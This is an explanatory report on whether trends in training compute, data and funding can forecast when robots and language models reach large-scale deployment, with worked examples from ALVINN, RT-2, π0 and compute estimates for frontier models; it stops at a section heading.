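# How well trends in compute, data and funding forecast progress in robots and language models

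## The forecasting argument and the terms it uses

Language models are programs that write text, and increasingly code, in reply to requests in ordinary language. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best known. Most robots at work today carry out a single task that an engineer programmed. A newer and much less common kind runs on a program closely related to a language model and learns its movements from examples.

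Forecasts of when robots or language models will be in wide use often begin with trend extrapolation, which means measuring how fast some quantity has grown and assuming it will keep growing at that rate. The quantities are mostly inputs, such as the computation and data used to build a system and the money that pays for both. Some of these inputs have grown steadily for a decade or more. However, several steps lie between a larger computer and a robot that can stock shelves unattended, and a problem at any of them can make the forecast wrong.

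### Neural networks, language models and robot policies

A neural network is a program made of layers of simple units. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each one by a stored weight, adds up the results and passes a number on. These weights make up nearly all of the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what it does. The largest language models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. Training sets their values automatically. The network produces an output for an example, and an algorithm measures the error and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Developers repeat this over very large numbers of examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of an image network whose first layers might come to detect edges and simple shapes, and whose deeper layers might detect faces,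 although no one wrote a rule for either. Deep learning is the training of networks with many layers. Most leading systems use a design called the transformer, which has a mechanism for picking out the parts of the input that matter most for interpreting the rest.

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations used to train a model. One floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single multiplication or addition of two numbers. Engineers measure a chip's speed separately, in operations per second.

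A language model is a neural network that predicts the next fragment of a text from what comes before it. To write a reply, it predicts one fragment, adds that to the text and predicts again. Developers train such a model in two main stages. Pre-training, the first and larger stage, uses web pages, books, program code and other broad data not chosen for one task. Post-training then adapts the model, for instance by training it on good answers to instructions or by rewarding correct solutions to mathematical problems. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, earlier gains came largely from bigger models and from more data and computing power in pre-training, but gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used. A forecaster who tracks only the size of pre-training runs will therefore miss part of what now drives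 progress.

The corresponding part of a robot is the robot policy, the trained network that turns camera images and other sensor readings into movements. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot's operation as a cycle. Sensors measure the body and its surroundings, a model selects an action, a controller computes the commands for the motors, and the sensors register what changed. New readings can change the robot's next action without altering the model's parameters, which developers update by retraining it.

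Many recent policies are vision-language-action models. Developers take a model already pre-trained on images and text and train it further until it outputs movements. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) describes the model as receiving a written instruction, recent views from several cameras and readings of the robot's own joints, and predicting a short run of actions at a time. The further training is commonly imitation learning, in which the policy learns to reproduce recorded demonstrations. A person often supplies these by teleoperation, controlling the robot remotely while a computer logs the images and movements. Pre-training gives the policy a good deal of knowledge about what cups look like and what people mean by "put it on the shelf", but the policy still has to learn how to grip a particular cup. Gao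 and colleagues point out that attempts on a real robot take time, equipment and energy, and often require a person to supervise the robot or reset the scene.

### Four premises

A clear statement of the forecasting argument for AI in general is Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*. Epoch AI is a research organisation that collects data on AI development, and Google DeepMind, one of the companies whose field it forecasts, commissioned the work. The baseline method is to look at how an input has grown, investigate the causes, and assume that the growth will go on unless there is some obvious reason for it to stop. Rising investment lets training compute rise, more compute brings better performance, and better performance makes further investment worthwhile. Carried through to deployment, and widened to take in robots, the argument needs four premises:

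1. Compute, data and funding will keep growing at known rates.
2. Performance follows these inputs by a stable relation.
3. Performance on tests turns into reliable work.
4. Reliable work turns into deployment at a foreseeable pace.

The argument yields a date only if all four premises hold. If one fails, the technology may still arrive, possibly even early, but the trend lines no longer indicate when. Even if each premise is fairly likely to hold, all four together may not be. To take an invented figure, if each had an 80 percent chance of holding and they were independent, the chance that all four hold would be only about 41 percent. They are probably not independent. Disappointing deployment would cut the revenue that pays for the next round of chips, so a failure of premise 4 can cause premise 1 to fail. Links like this raise the chance that all four premises hold, and also the chance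 that several fail together.

Premise 1 has the most data behind it. Epoch AI explains that the trends are exponential because growth is proportional to current size, as with economies and investments. The rate is less settled than the word "known" suggests, because it depends on the years a forecaster picks. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* (2026) reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, more slowly than during a surge in 2023. A forecast based on 2023 alone would therefore have been much too high.

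Premise 2 rests on scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a model's error to its size, training data or training compute. According to Epoch AI, training with more compute, power and data has consistently led to better performance. This pattern helps forecast progress only on tasks where models have already begun to improve, because other tasks have no trend to extend. Partly for this reason, Epoch AI declines to forecast when a system will match skilled people at every cognitive task. Instead, it gives a minimum expectation by identifying tasks on which further scaling should bring continued progress. New training methods complicate even this forecast. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, brought breakthroughs on several tests once developers found an effective way to train them. Many researchers had expected something similar, and the method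 needed large models to work, so the breakthroughs are consistent with the view that compute is the main driver of progress. They still show how hard it is to predict a jump in performance from earlier results.

Premise 3 extends the argument from the laboratory to real-world use. Developers measure performance on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which benchmark results often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice because the tests leave out much of the complexity of real tasks. Epoch AI takes a more favourable view, citing some evidence from software engineering and biology that progress on benchmarks accompanies progress in real use. Both views can be right, because a score can rise along with usefulness while still overstating it by a wide margin. In that case, a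 forecast based on benchmarks would get the direction of progress right but the date too early.

The gap has an extra cause in robots, since success depends on what happens to objects. Gao and colleagues use the example of a robot that has to find a cup, wash it and put it in a given place. If the gripper misses the cup, the robot may have had an outdated estimate of its position, chosen an unsuitable grip or moved too late, and the miss alone is not enough to tell which. Even if the robot makes every motion correctly, the cup may not be clean. A language model can make comparable mistakes, but a person can discard a bad paragraph, while a dropped cup may end the task.

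Premise 4 concerns buyers, factories and rules. Robots and language models differ most plainly here. A company can copy software almost instantly, but Denain and Rivière (2026) stress in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that workers must build each robot from physical components in a factory. Outside institutions can also determine how fast AI has an effect. Epoch AI observes that the drugs regulators will approve by 2030 are already in development, so under present rules, AI is unlikely to bring new ones to market by then, however good it becomes at designing them.

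### How to compute a date from a growth rate

Forecasters usually plot these trends on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor, such as from 1 to 10 to 100. A quantity that grows by a constant factor every year forms a straight line on this scale, and faster growth makes the line steeper. To extrapolate, forecasters extend the line and see when it reaches the level of interest.

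The same can be done by formula. If a quantity grows by a fixed factor each year, then after *t* years its value is the current value times that factor raised to the power *t*. Setting this equal to the target and taking natural logarithms (ln) of both sides gives

time in years = ln(target / current) / ln(yearly growth factor)

Suppose, hypothetically, that a system needs 100 times as much of some input as it has now. If that input quadruples every year, the wait is ln(100) / ln(4), or 3.3 years, and if it only doubles every year, the wait is 6.6 years. Replacing target / current with 2 gives the doubling time, which is how long a quantity takes to double. Growth of 2.5 times a year means a doubling time of about nine months.

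Some mistakes affect the formula's result more than others. If the forecaster in the invented case has the target wrong, and the system really needs a thousandfold rise, the wait at 4 times a year grows from 3.3 to 5.0 years, which is tolerable given that the target was off by a factor of ten. At 2 times a year, the same mistake adds 3.3 years. Errors in the growth rate do more damage over long waits because they compound every year. The formula also needs a target. For an input such as training compute, the target has to come from premise 2, which must include the amount of compute that corresponds to the performance in question, and often nobody knows that amount.

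The formula also contains no limit, though real trends have them. Epoch AI projects that the training compute of the largest models will grow by a factor of 4 to 5 a year, while the total installed capacity of leading AI chips will grow by a factor of only 2.3. Training compute can grow faster than capacity for a while because one of the largest training runs uses only about 2.5 percent of installed capacity. At these rates, that share would grow by a factor of roughly 1.7 to 2.2 each year. By the threshold formula, it would reach 100 percent, a fortyfold increase, five to seven years after 2025 if training runs do not get longer. Epoch AI's forecast ends in 2030, at the start of that range. Extending the compute trend to 2035 would require more chips than the capacity trend provides.

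### What counts as large-scale deployment

A forecast date must also refer to a specific event, and "widespread use" is too vague to be one. Here, large-scale deployment means routine productive use, measured against thresholds chosen for this reference. Other defensible thresholds would give different dates.

The two yardsticks for language models are reach, meaning that a billion people use them every week, and depth, meaning that more than half of all firms use them, not just more than half of large firms. Reach alone is a poor measure of how much work the models do, because a person who asks one question a week counts the same as a programmer who uses a model all day. ChatGPT alone has already met the yardstick for reach. OpenAI says the service passed a billion weekly users in August 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*.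 By December, it had more than 1.2 billion weekly users and a little over 100 million paying users, about one in twelve, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026).

The threshold for robots is a million general-purpose robots bought each year for productive work. A general-purpose robot is one meant to do many different physical tasks, whatever its shape. An arm on a wheeled base qualifies if it can switch from one kind of job to another, but a humanoid that only lifts one kind of box does not. Sales of a million a year would mean that such robots had become an ordinary purchase, but they would still be far from replacing much labour, because billions of people do physical work. The thresholds for robots and chatbots are not equally hard to reach, since trying a chatbot is free and buying a robot is an investment, so the dates for the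 two are not directly comparable.

Demonstrations, pilots and pre-orders make news, but they fall outside the robot yardstick. A demonstration shows that a robot did a task at least once, possibly after many failed attempts or with a person at the controls. In a pilot, a customer tries out a few machines, often with the supplier's engineers close by. A pre-order records an intention to buy, which the customer may drop. *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's association, gives a fair picture of the present stage, in which there are impressive pilot projects with humanoids, but most applications are still specialised and many need teleoperation. A short video cannot establish a humanoid's cycle time, energy consumption or maintenance cost. According to IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026*, humanoids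 must match existing automation on all three to compete with it.

Purchases for research or marketing also don't count, and including them can badly distort a forecast. Denain and Rivière estimate that makers built about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output is doubling every six months. At that pace, by the threshold formula, output would reach a million a year in about three years. They think the trend is probably anomalous because it starts from such a small base and most buyers want the machines for research or publicity.

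IFR's *New World Robotics Data by International Federation of Robotics reveal* (2026) reports that factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025 and had 5 million in operation. The formal definition of an industrial robot includes the word "multipurpose", which can cause confusion. It means that engineers can reprogram the arm for a different job, but in practice a welding robot only welds until someone does so. Suppliers also sold almost 34.2 million consumer robots in 2025, according to IFR, mostly mass-market household machines such as robot vacuum cleaners. If these counted, robot sales would have passed a million a year long ago, even though none of these machines could follow instructions to clear a table and later fold the laundry.

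## Old neural methods, larger models and pre-training

A forecaster who extends a trend in compute or data assumes that more of either will keep having the same effect. That assumption is safest when developers only scale up their existing methods. New inventions weaken it, because trends don't show when the next one will come. Neural networks still learn in much the same way as they did in the 1980s, but their internal design is newer, and so is the practice of training one network on web data before giving it a specific task.

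### Backpropagation

Nearly all the networks in this field adjust their weights by backpropagation, which Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) presented as a new learning procedure in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*. Hidden units, the ones between input and output, are difficult to train because a training example gives the right answer only for the output. Backpropagation works backwards from the error at the output, using the chain rule of calculus to find how much each weight contributed to it.

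An invented network with one input, one hidden unit and one output shows the steps. The input is 1, the first weight is 0.5 and the second weight is 2, so the hidden unit passes on 0.5 and the output is 1. The desired output is 2. If the error is half the squared difference between the two outputs, it starts at 0.5, and its slope with respect to the output is 1 − 2 = −1. The second weight multiplies the hidden value of 0.5, so its slope is −1 × 0.5 = −0.5. The first weight multiplies the input of 1 and affects the output through the second weight, so its slope is −1 × 2 × 1 = −2. The algorithm then moves each weight against its slope, in this case by a tenth of the slope's size. The weights become 0.7 and 2.05, the output rises to about 1.44, and the error falls to about 0.16.

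A real network also passes each unit's sum through a curved function, because without one, several layers could do no more than a single layer. The backward pass takes only about twice as much computation as the forward pass, however many weights there are, so the procedure is still practical with billions of them. Rumelhart and his co-authors stressed that hidden units come to represent useful features of the task, which set the method apart from simpler, earlier methods such as the perceptron.

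### ALVINN, a network that learned to steer

ALVINN, short for Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network, steered a modified Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. Pomerleau's *ALVINN* (1989) describes a network with 1,217 inputs: 960 from a camera image of 30 by 32 points, 256 from a laser range finder, and one indicating whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image. The inputs fed 29 hidden units, which fed 46 outputs, 45 of which represented steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. Every unit connected to every unit in the next layer, so the network had 1,217 × 29 + 29 × 46 weights, or about 36,600.

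The first ALVINN learned from 1,200 simulated road images. A program drew the roads and calculated the correct steering, which was the curve that would bring the van to the centre of the road seven metres ahead, so the network did not learn by imitating a driver. After 40 passes through the images, it chose a direction within two units of the correct one about 90 percent of the time on new simulated roads. It then drove the real van along a 400-metre path through a wood at half a metre per second. A hand-written vision program at the same university drove the course about as accurately at twice the speed, but programs of that kind had taken many months to develop, whereas the network trained in half an hour.

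Simulation soon became a limitation. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* reports that a network trained on simulated roads with gentler bends than the test road became confused at a sharp one. Pomerleau replaced the simulator with a human driver. In the version described in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, a person drove the van for about five minutes at 4 miles per hour, and the network learned to match the person's steering from the sensor image. This was imitation learning in the modern sense. The network had shrunk to 960 inputs, 5 hidden units and 30 outputs, or about 4,950 weights, yet it drove at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed.

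Pomerleau ran into two problems that designers of robot policies still face. The first was that a competent driver stays in the middle of the road, so the recordings contained no examples of steering back after a mistake. He solved this by shifting and rotating each camera image to create 14 more, in which the van seemed out of position, and correcting the steering to match. The second was that a long straight stretch could make the network lose its ability to take bends, so he kept a store of 200 varied examples and replaced only 15 at a time.

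A current robot policy shows how much the scale has changed. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes a vision-language-action model from the company Physical Intelligence that folds laundry, clears tables and packs groceries. Newer models exist, but this one is unusually well documented.

| | ALVINN, first version | ALVINN, later version | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | One 30 × 32 camera image and one 8 × 32 range-finder image | One 30 × 32 image | Two or three camera images, a written instruction and joint positions |
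| Parameters | About 36,600 | About 4,950 | 3.3 billion |
| Training examples for control | 1,200 simulated images | About 50 live images, each expanded to 15 | 903 million recorded moments, plus public robot datasets |
| Earlier training on web data | None | None | Yes |
| Output | One steering direction | One steering direction | A run of 50 movements |

π0 has about 90,000 times as many parameters as the first ALVINN and, from the company's own recordings alone, about 750,000 times as many examples of control. Both networks learn by backpropagation from examples of correct behaviour. The recovery problem is still there too. Black and colleagues observe that a policy trained only on high-quality demonstrations does not learn to correct mistakes, because such demonstrations rarely contain any. They deal with this by pre-training on a broad mix of robot recordings of uneven quality, and then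 post-training on a smaller set of good ones. The broad mix teaches the policy how to recover, much as the shifted images did for ALVINN.

ALVINN's history also shows that a larger network is worthwhile only when the training data is broad enough to require it. Pomerleau made his network smaller because five hidden units were enough for the roads it had to drive. He found it more efficient to train a separate network for each type of road than one for all of them, and each network depended heavily on what it had seen in training. One that learned on a dirt road with a ditch on the right swerved from side to side when it drove the same road the other way, because the ditch was now on the left. Extra parameters would hardly have fixed that, and nobody in 1990 had robot data broad enough to make them worthwhile.

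### Next-word prediction and the transformer

Language models got their broad data by changing the task. The steps are as follows.

1. A program cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each one with a list of numbers.
2. The network processes these lists and gives every token in its vocabulary a score for how well it would fit next.
3. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. Each score becomes a power of the constant *e*, and each result is then divided by their total.
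4. The program looks up the token that actually came next. The error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave it.
5. Backpropagation adjusts the weights, and the process moves on to further text.

Suppose the text reads "She put the cup on the" and the next word is "table". If the network gives "table" a probability of 0.20, the error is 1.61. If a later version gives it 0.25, the error falls to 1.39. No one has to label the text, because it already contains the answer at every position. ALVINN needed a simulator or a driver to provide its answers, but a language model can train on almost any written text. Predicting the next word well also requires much knowledge about things like cups and tables, and that knowledge later proved useful for robots.

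The network in step 2 is now usually a transformer, which Vaswani and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Its main mechanism, attention, computes three lists of numbers from each token, called the query, the key and the value. The network compares one token's query with the keys of the tokens before it, converts the results into weights that add up to one, and uses these weights to sum the values. In "the cup fell because it was wet", the token "it" can draw most of its information from "cup". Earlier designs, such as the long short-term memory network (LSTM), processed a text one token at a time and had to store everything from the earlier tokens in a memory of fixed size. During training, a transformer processes all positions of a text at once, which suits chips that do many multiplications in parallel.

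So the transformer is a new method, but its great strength is that it makes good use of scale. Reinforcement learning on top of a pre-trained model also makes good use of scale. In reinforcement learning, the network makes attempts, a program or a person scores them, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more probable. This decades-old method works poorly when the network almost never succeeds, because there is then little to reinforce.

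Pre-training makes a network more likely to earn the rewards that reinforcement learning depends on. Suppose a task takes 20 correct choices in a row. A network that gets each choice right one time in ten would succeed about once in 10²⁰ attempts, so in practice it would never receive a reward. If pre-training raises the chance for each choice to nine in ten, about 12 percent of attempts succeed, which is often enough for reinforcement learning to work. *Physical AI*, a monograph by a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, lists reinforcement learning as a separate stage for robots, after pre-training and supervised training on demonstrations. π0, as first published, went through only the supervised stages.

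### How a pre-trained model becomes a robot policy

Robotics engineers used to build a separate model for each application, often as a chain of modules. *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* (Sartor and Thompson, 2024) describes a recent shift towards large pre-trained policies that convert sensor readings directly into movements. These policies usually start from a vision-language model, which is a language model that also takes images. A first network converts each image into lists of numbers like those used for words, and the rest of the model processes both together. Such a model can answer a question about a photograph, but it has not yet been trained to produce movements.

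In *RT-2*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind trained the model to write robot movements as text. Each movement specifies the change in the arm's position along three axes, the change in its rotation about three axes, and how far the gripper opens. The team divided the range of each of these quantities into 256 equal intervals and numbered them. With one more number to signal whether the task is finished, a movement becomes a string such as "1 128 124 136 121 158 111 255". During training, the model receives a camera image and a question asking what the robot should do to carry out an instruction, and the correct answer is the string for the demonstrated movement. Training uses the next-token error described above, so imitation learning in RT-2 is the same calculation as next-word prediction.

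The robot data came from 13 robots that worked in an office kitchen over 17 months. The team's preferred training method mixed these recordings with the original web data so that the model would not lose what it had learned about images and words. Pomerleau had kept old examples for the same reason, on a much smaller scale. During operation, the software limited the model's output to valid movement tokens. The largest version, with 55 billion parameters, ran on Google's servers and could update the arm's movement only one to three times a second.

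That rate is too slow for folding a shirt. π0 instead combines an open vision-language model of 3 billion parameters, called PaliGemma, with a smaller network of 300 million parameters, called the action expert. PaliGemma takes in the images and the instruction. The action expert starts without pre-training, draws on PaliGemma through attention, and outputs movements as continuous numbers, 50 movements at a time. The fastest robots carry out 50 a second. Computing each set of 50 takes about 73 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card.

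The action expert produces movements by flow matching, a relative of the diffusion method that many image generators use. During training, the program blends a recorded movement with random noise and trains the network to predict the direction from the noise to the recording. To produce a movement, the network starts with pure noise and follows its own predictions for ten short steps. For example, if one number in the recording is 0.8 and the noise is −0.2, the correct direction is 0.8 − (−0.2) = 1.0, and ten steps of 0.1 lead from −0.2 to 0.8.

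Starting from random noise helps when more than one movement would be right, because different noise leads to different results and the network can settle on one good movement. A robot can reach around a bottle on the left or on the right, but a network that averages the two will knock the bottle over. ALVINN had a similar weakness at a fork in the road, where it could favour two very different directions at once and make the van waver between them. The systems of the 1980s had no methods like this, and π0 depends on them for the delicate tasks it performs.

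### What web pre-training adds for robots

The best published numbers on this question come from RT-2, because the team trained the same design with and without web data. They tested each model on objects, backgrounds and rooms that were not in the robot recordings. The table below shows average success rates on these unfamiliar cases. It also includes RT-1, the team's earlier and much smaller model, which learned from the same robot recordings without a pre-trained vision-language model.

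| Model | Parameters | Pre-trained on web images and text | Data in later training | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | 35 million | No | Robot | 32% |
| RT-2 | 5 billion | No | Robot | 9% |
| RT-2 | 5 billion | Yes | Robot | 42% |
| RT-2 | 5 billion | Yes | Robot and web | 44% |
| RT-2 | 55 billion | Yes | Robot | 52% |
| RT-2 | 55 billion | Yes | Robot and web | 63% |

The jump from 9 to 42 percent is the cleanest comparison, but it probably makes web pre-training look more valuable than it is. Few engineers would train a 5-billion-parameter model from scratch on so few recordings, and the small RT-1 did far better without web pre-training. Measured against RT-1, the gain is still large, at 10 to 12 points for the 5-billion-parameter model and 20 to 31 points for the largest one. On tasks that appeared in the recordings, the largest RT-2 did no better than RT-1, scoring 91 percent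 to RT-1's 92.

Web data therefore helped the robot deal with things it had not met before. The difference was greatest for instructions that need general knowledge, such as moving an apple to the number 3 or picking a healthy snack. The largest RT-2 model succeeded on 60 percent of these instructions, compared with 17 percent for RT-1. However, Brohan and colleagues report that the robot gained no new motions from the web data. They list folding a towel, wiping with a cloth and grasping an object by its handle among the things it did badly. In one test, RT-2 correctly found a pen, but the pen rolled off the table when the robot pushed it.

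The evidence from π0 supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Black and colleagues compared it with π0-small, which has 470 million parameters and does not start from a vision-language model. Averaged over ten trials per task, π0 followed spoken-style commands much more accurately and did better on the tasks overall. They concede that the comparison is unfair because the models also differ in size. A large model is hard to train without pre-training, so the effects of size and pre-training are difficult to separate. π0-small also had some pre-training, since it used pre-trained components for reading images and text.

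Another experiment tested pre-training on robot recordings by adapting π0 to new tasks with different amounts of data. On the task of putting a plastic container in a microwave, π0 was clearly better than competing methods after one hour of demonstrations, but about level with them after five. The broad training seems mainly to have reduced the need to collect examples for that task. Pre-training does not help every design, since the strongest of the older methods were trained only on the target task and did better than two policies with large-scale pre-training.

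*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning*, the 2026 paper mentioned earlier, reports that pretrained robot policies resist forgetting earlier tasks as they learn new ones. If this holds up in daily use, it would matter for deployment, because a general-purpose robot has to learn new jobs without losing the old ones. It would also mean that pre-training eases a problem that Pomerleau could only manage by choosing which examples to keep.

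It is less clear whether better language models will keep producing better robots. The blogger ameliakmichael argues that the link is weak. Robot developers mostly use small open models, such as the 3-billion-parameter one in π0 or a 7-billion-parameter one in Figure's Helix, and once a model can reliably identify the objects on a table, further progress in language does little to help the robot handle them. In RT-2, however, increasing the model's size from 5 to 55 billion parameters added 10 to 19 points. The blogger's argument is compatible with this result if the test mostly measures recognition of unfamiliar things, as RT-2's did, and if developers then have to use small models to run fast enough on the robot. Size was not decisive even in RT-2, since a 12-billion-parameter version built on a different pre-trained model averaged 62 percent, the same as the 55-billion-parameter version.

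Forecasters therefore cannot simply use the growth of language models to predict the growth of robot policies. But the same blogger cautions that a sufficiently capable general model might build realistic simulations or extract movements from ordinary video, and that robots could then improve faster than any trend in robot data suggests. This is speculation, and she notes that coding assistants have not yet sped up robotics dramatically.

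### Dividing progress between compute and algorithms

Researchers have tried to estimate how much of the progress in language models comes from scale and how much from better methods. The usual measure is the compute a model needs to reach a fixed level of performance. If a new method needs only a third of the compute, that counts as a threefold gain in efficiency.

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho and colleagues (2024) analysed more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on standard tests of next-word prediction. They found that the compute needed for a given score had halved roughly every eight months, or fallen by a factor of about 3 a year. They also concluded that growth in compute had contributed more to overall progress than better algorithms had. If compute grows by a factor of 4 to 5 a year, as Epoch AI projects for the largest models, algorithms account for a little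 over 40 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale. This estimate is now mainly of historical interest because it ends in 2023 and covers only pre-training, so it misses the later gains from reinforcement learning.

Using a single rate of progress also assumes that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute in a small model as in a large one, which looks doubtful. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by removing important inventions of the period from small models, one after another, to see how much efficiency each had added. They set out to explain an estimated 22,000-fold total gain between 2012 and 2023, but their experiments accounted for less than a factor of 10. Earlier papers suggest that the inventions they had not tested added less than another factor of 10, which left the total below 100.

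The researchers found most of the missing gain when they varied the size of the models. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute, while the advantages of many other inventions changed little. They could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to the transformer, by extending this pattern to the largest models of the period. Those models were much larger than any they trained, so the exact figure is less certain than the pattern. If the pattern is right, algorithmic progress for small models was much slower than forecasters had assumed.

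When an algorithm helps more at larger scale, there is no single correct way to divide progress between compute and algorithms. In an invented example, an old and a new method perform equally well at one unit of compute, and above that level the new method with *C* units matches the old one with *C* to the power 1.2. To match the new method at 100,000 units, the old one needs 10 times as much compute, and at 10 billion units it needs 100 times as much. A field that moves from the old method at 100,000 units to the new method at 10 billion would have needed 10 million times as much compute to make the same progress with the old method alone. Of this, a factor of 100,000 comes from extra compute and a factor of 10 from the new method at the original scale. The remaining factor of 10 exists only because both changed, so an analyst can correctly credit it to either the algorithm or the compute.

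Robots show a similar effect. A model with 5 billion parameters trained on robot data alone scored 9 percent, so extra size helped only with pre-training and otherwise hurt performance. Reinforcement learning that depends on a strong pre-trained model is another example. Compute and new algorithms may therefore not be independent sources of progress in the future either. If growth in compute slowed, developers might also gain less from new algorithms, and a forecast that slowed only the growth in compute would still be too optimistic.

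A separate dispute concerns catch-up, the rate at which the training compute needed to match an earlier model's performance falls. For models released between 2023 and 2025, the estimates are far higher than a factor of 3 a year. Fitting a trend at each of about a dozen benchmark scores gives a median of about 16 times a year, and an average weighted by judgement gives nearly 60. The estimates for individual scores range from about 2 to about 30,000, which shows how little data each is based on. Leaving out two models that used exceptional amounts of compute lowers the weighted average to 44 but leaves the median at 16.

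Even the median probably overstates the improvement in methods. Newer models are more likely to have seen benchmark questions in training or to have been tuned towards them. Reasoning models shift some compute from training to use, which this measure does not count. Small models can also learn from the outputs of large ones, so their low training compute depends on someone having trained the large model first. Missing compute figures for many commercial models also distort the estimates, but probably downwards, because efficient models with unknown training compute cannot be included. Both sides of the dispute can agree that a factor of 3 is too low for catch-up, because it leaves out everything that happens after pre-training.

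The choice of efficiency rate has a large effect on a forecast. If compute grows by a factor of 4.5 a year and efficiency by a factor of 3, their product grows by a factor of 13.5 a year and takes 2.7 years to rise a thousandfold. If efficiency grows by a factor of 16 a year, the same rise takes 1.6 years. The faster rate applies to forecasts of when an existing ability will become cheap enough for wide use. It doesn't apply to forecasts of when the largest models will first acquire a new ability, because they have no stronger model to learn from.

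## Training compute for language models and for robots

Developers rarely publish how much compute they used to train a model, so outsiders mostly have to estimate it. The growth rates that forecasters extrapolate depend on those estimates.

### Estimating training compute

For a language model, the usual approximation is

training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, the forward pass uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, or two FLOP. The backward pass takes about twice as much compute, adding four FLOP. The rule holds for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the calculation should include only those parameters.

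Meta's Llama 3.1-405B is a dense model with 405 billion parameters. Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI lists the same figure and rates it as high-precision.

If a developer keeps the size of the model or its data secret, researchers can estimate training compute from the number of chips and how long they ran. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes Epoch AI's data, gives the example of a laboratory that reports training on 30,000 H100s for 45 days. The H100, an Nvidia chip, can do up to about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second, so these chips could do at most 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that time. Real runs do much less because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. The run would use about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 35 percent of top speed, and less than half of that at 15 percent. Epoch AI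 prefers to count operations where it can, since this avoids guessing the percentage.

A weaker method infers compute from benchmark scores. When Epoch AI tried it on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and by a factor of 4.6 for DeepSeek-v2. The figures for GPT-4o and several other closed models come from this method. They are usable in a rough growth curve, but citing them as evidence that more compute raises benchmark scores would be circular.

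Even the compute estimates that Epoch AI labels "confident" may be off by a factor of three in either direction, and those it labels "speculative" may be off by a factor of 31. Epoch AI has published two estimates for GPT-4.5: 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and, in its robotics study, 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Errors this large matter little over a period when compute grew more than a thousandfold, but they can hide a single year's growth.

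### The largest training runs since GPT-3

The table shows Epoch AI's estimates for some of the largest models.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 1 |
| PaLM (Google) | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 8 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 70 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google) | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 160 |
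| Llama 3.1-405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 120 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 1,100 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 1,600 |

Training compute grew by a factor of about 4.2 a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, fits a trend to the five largest models at each point in time and gets a factor of 5 a year since 2020, or a doubling every 5.2 months. The 90 percent interval is 4 to 6, which over three years compounds to between 64 and 216 times as much compute.

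Growth was uneven. For 14 months after Gemini 1.0 Ultra, no model in the series used more compute, and then Grok 3 used seven times as much. A forecaster looking only at 2024 would have concluded that the trend had stopped.

The same question is open again because the series has no reliable figures for the leading closed models of 2026. In September 2026, Epoch AI still named Grok 4, by then 14 months old, as the largest known training run. *My picture of the present in AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes guesses at model sizes based on the memory of the chips that each developer probably uses. The guess for GPT-5 is 300 to 900 billion parameters. Even with an exact parameter count, calculating its training compute would require the number of training tokens and the share of parameters that each token uses.

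If the trend has continued, it passed 10²⁷ FLOP around July 2026. The hardware for such a run exists. Epoch AI puts the capacity of Colossus 2, a data centre owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on how many 8-bit operations a chip can perform. If the whole site were devoted to one run at 35 percent of top speed, it could perform roughly 4.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days.

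Developers may have chosen not to do this. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, says that many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing and that companies reportedly no longer saw enough return from larger pre-training runs. Premise 1 therefore has good support for the period from 2020 to mid-2025. Since then, the evidence about training compute has been indirect, mostly from chips, data centres and spending.

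### What could bend the compute trend

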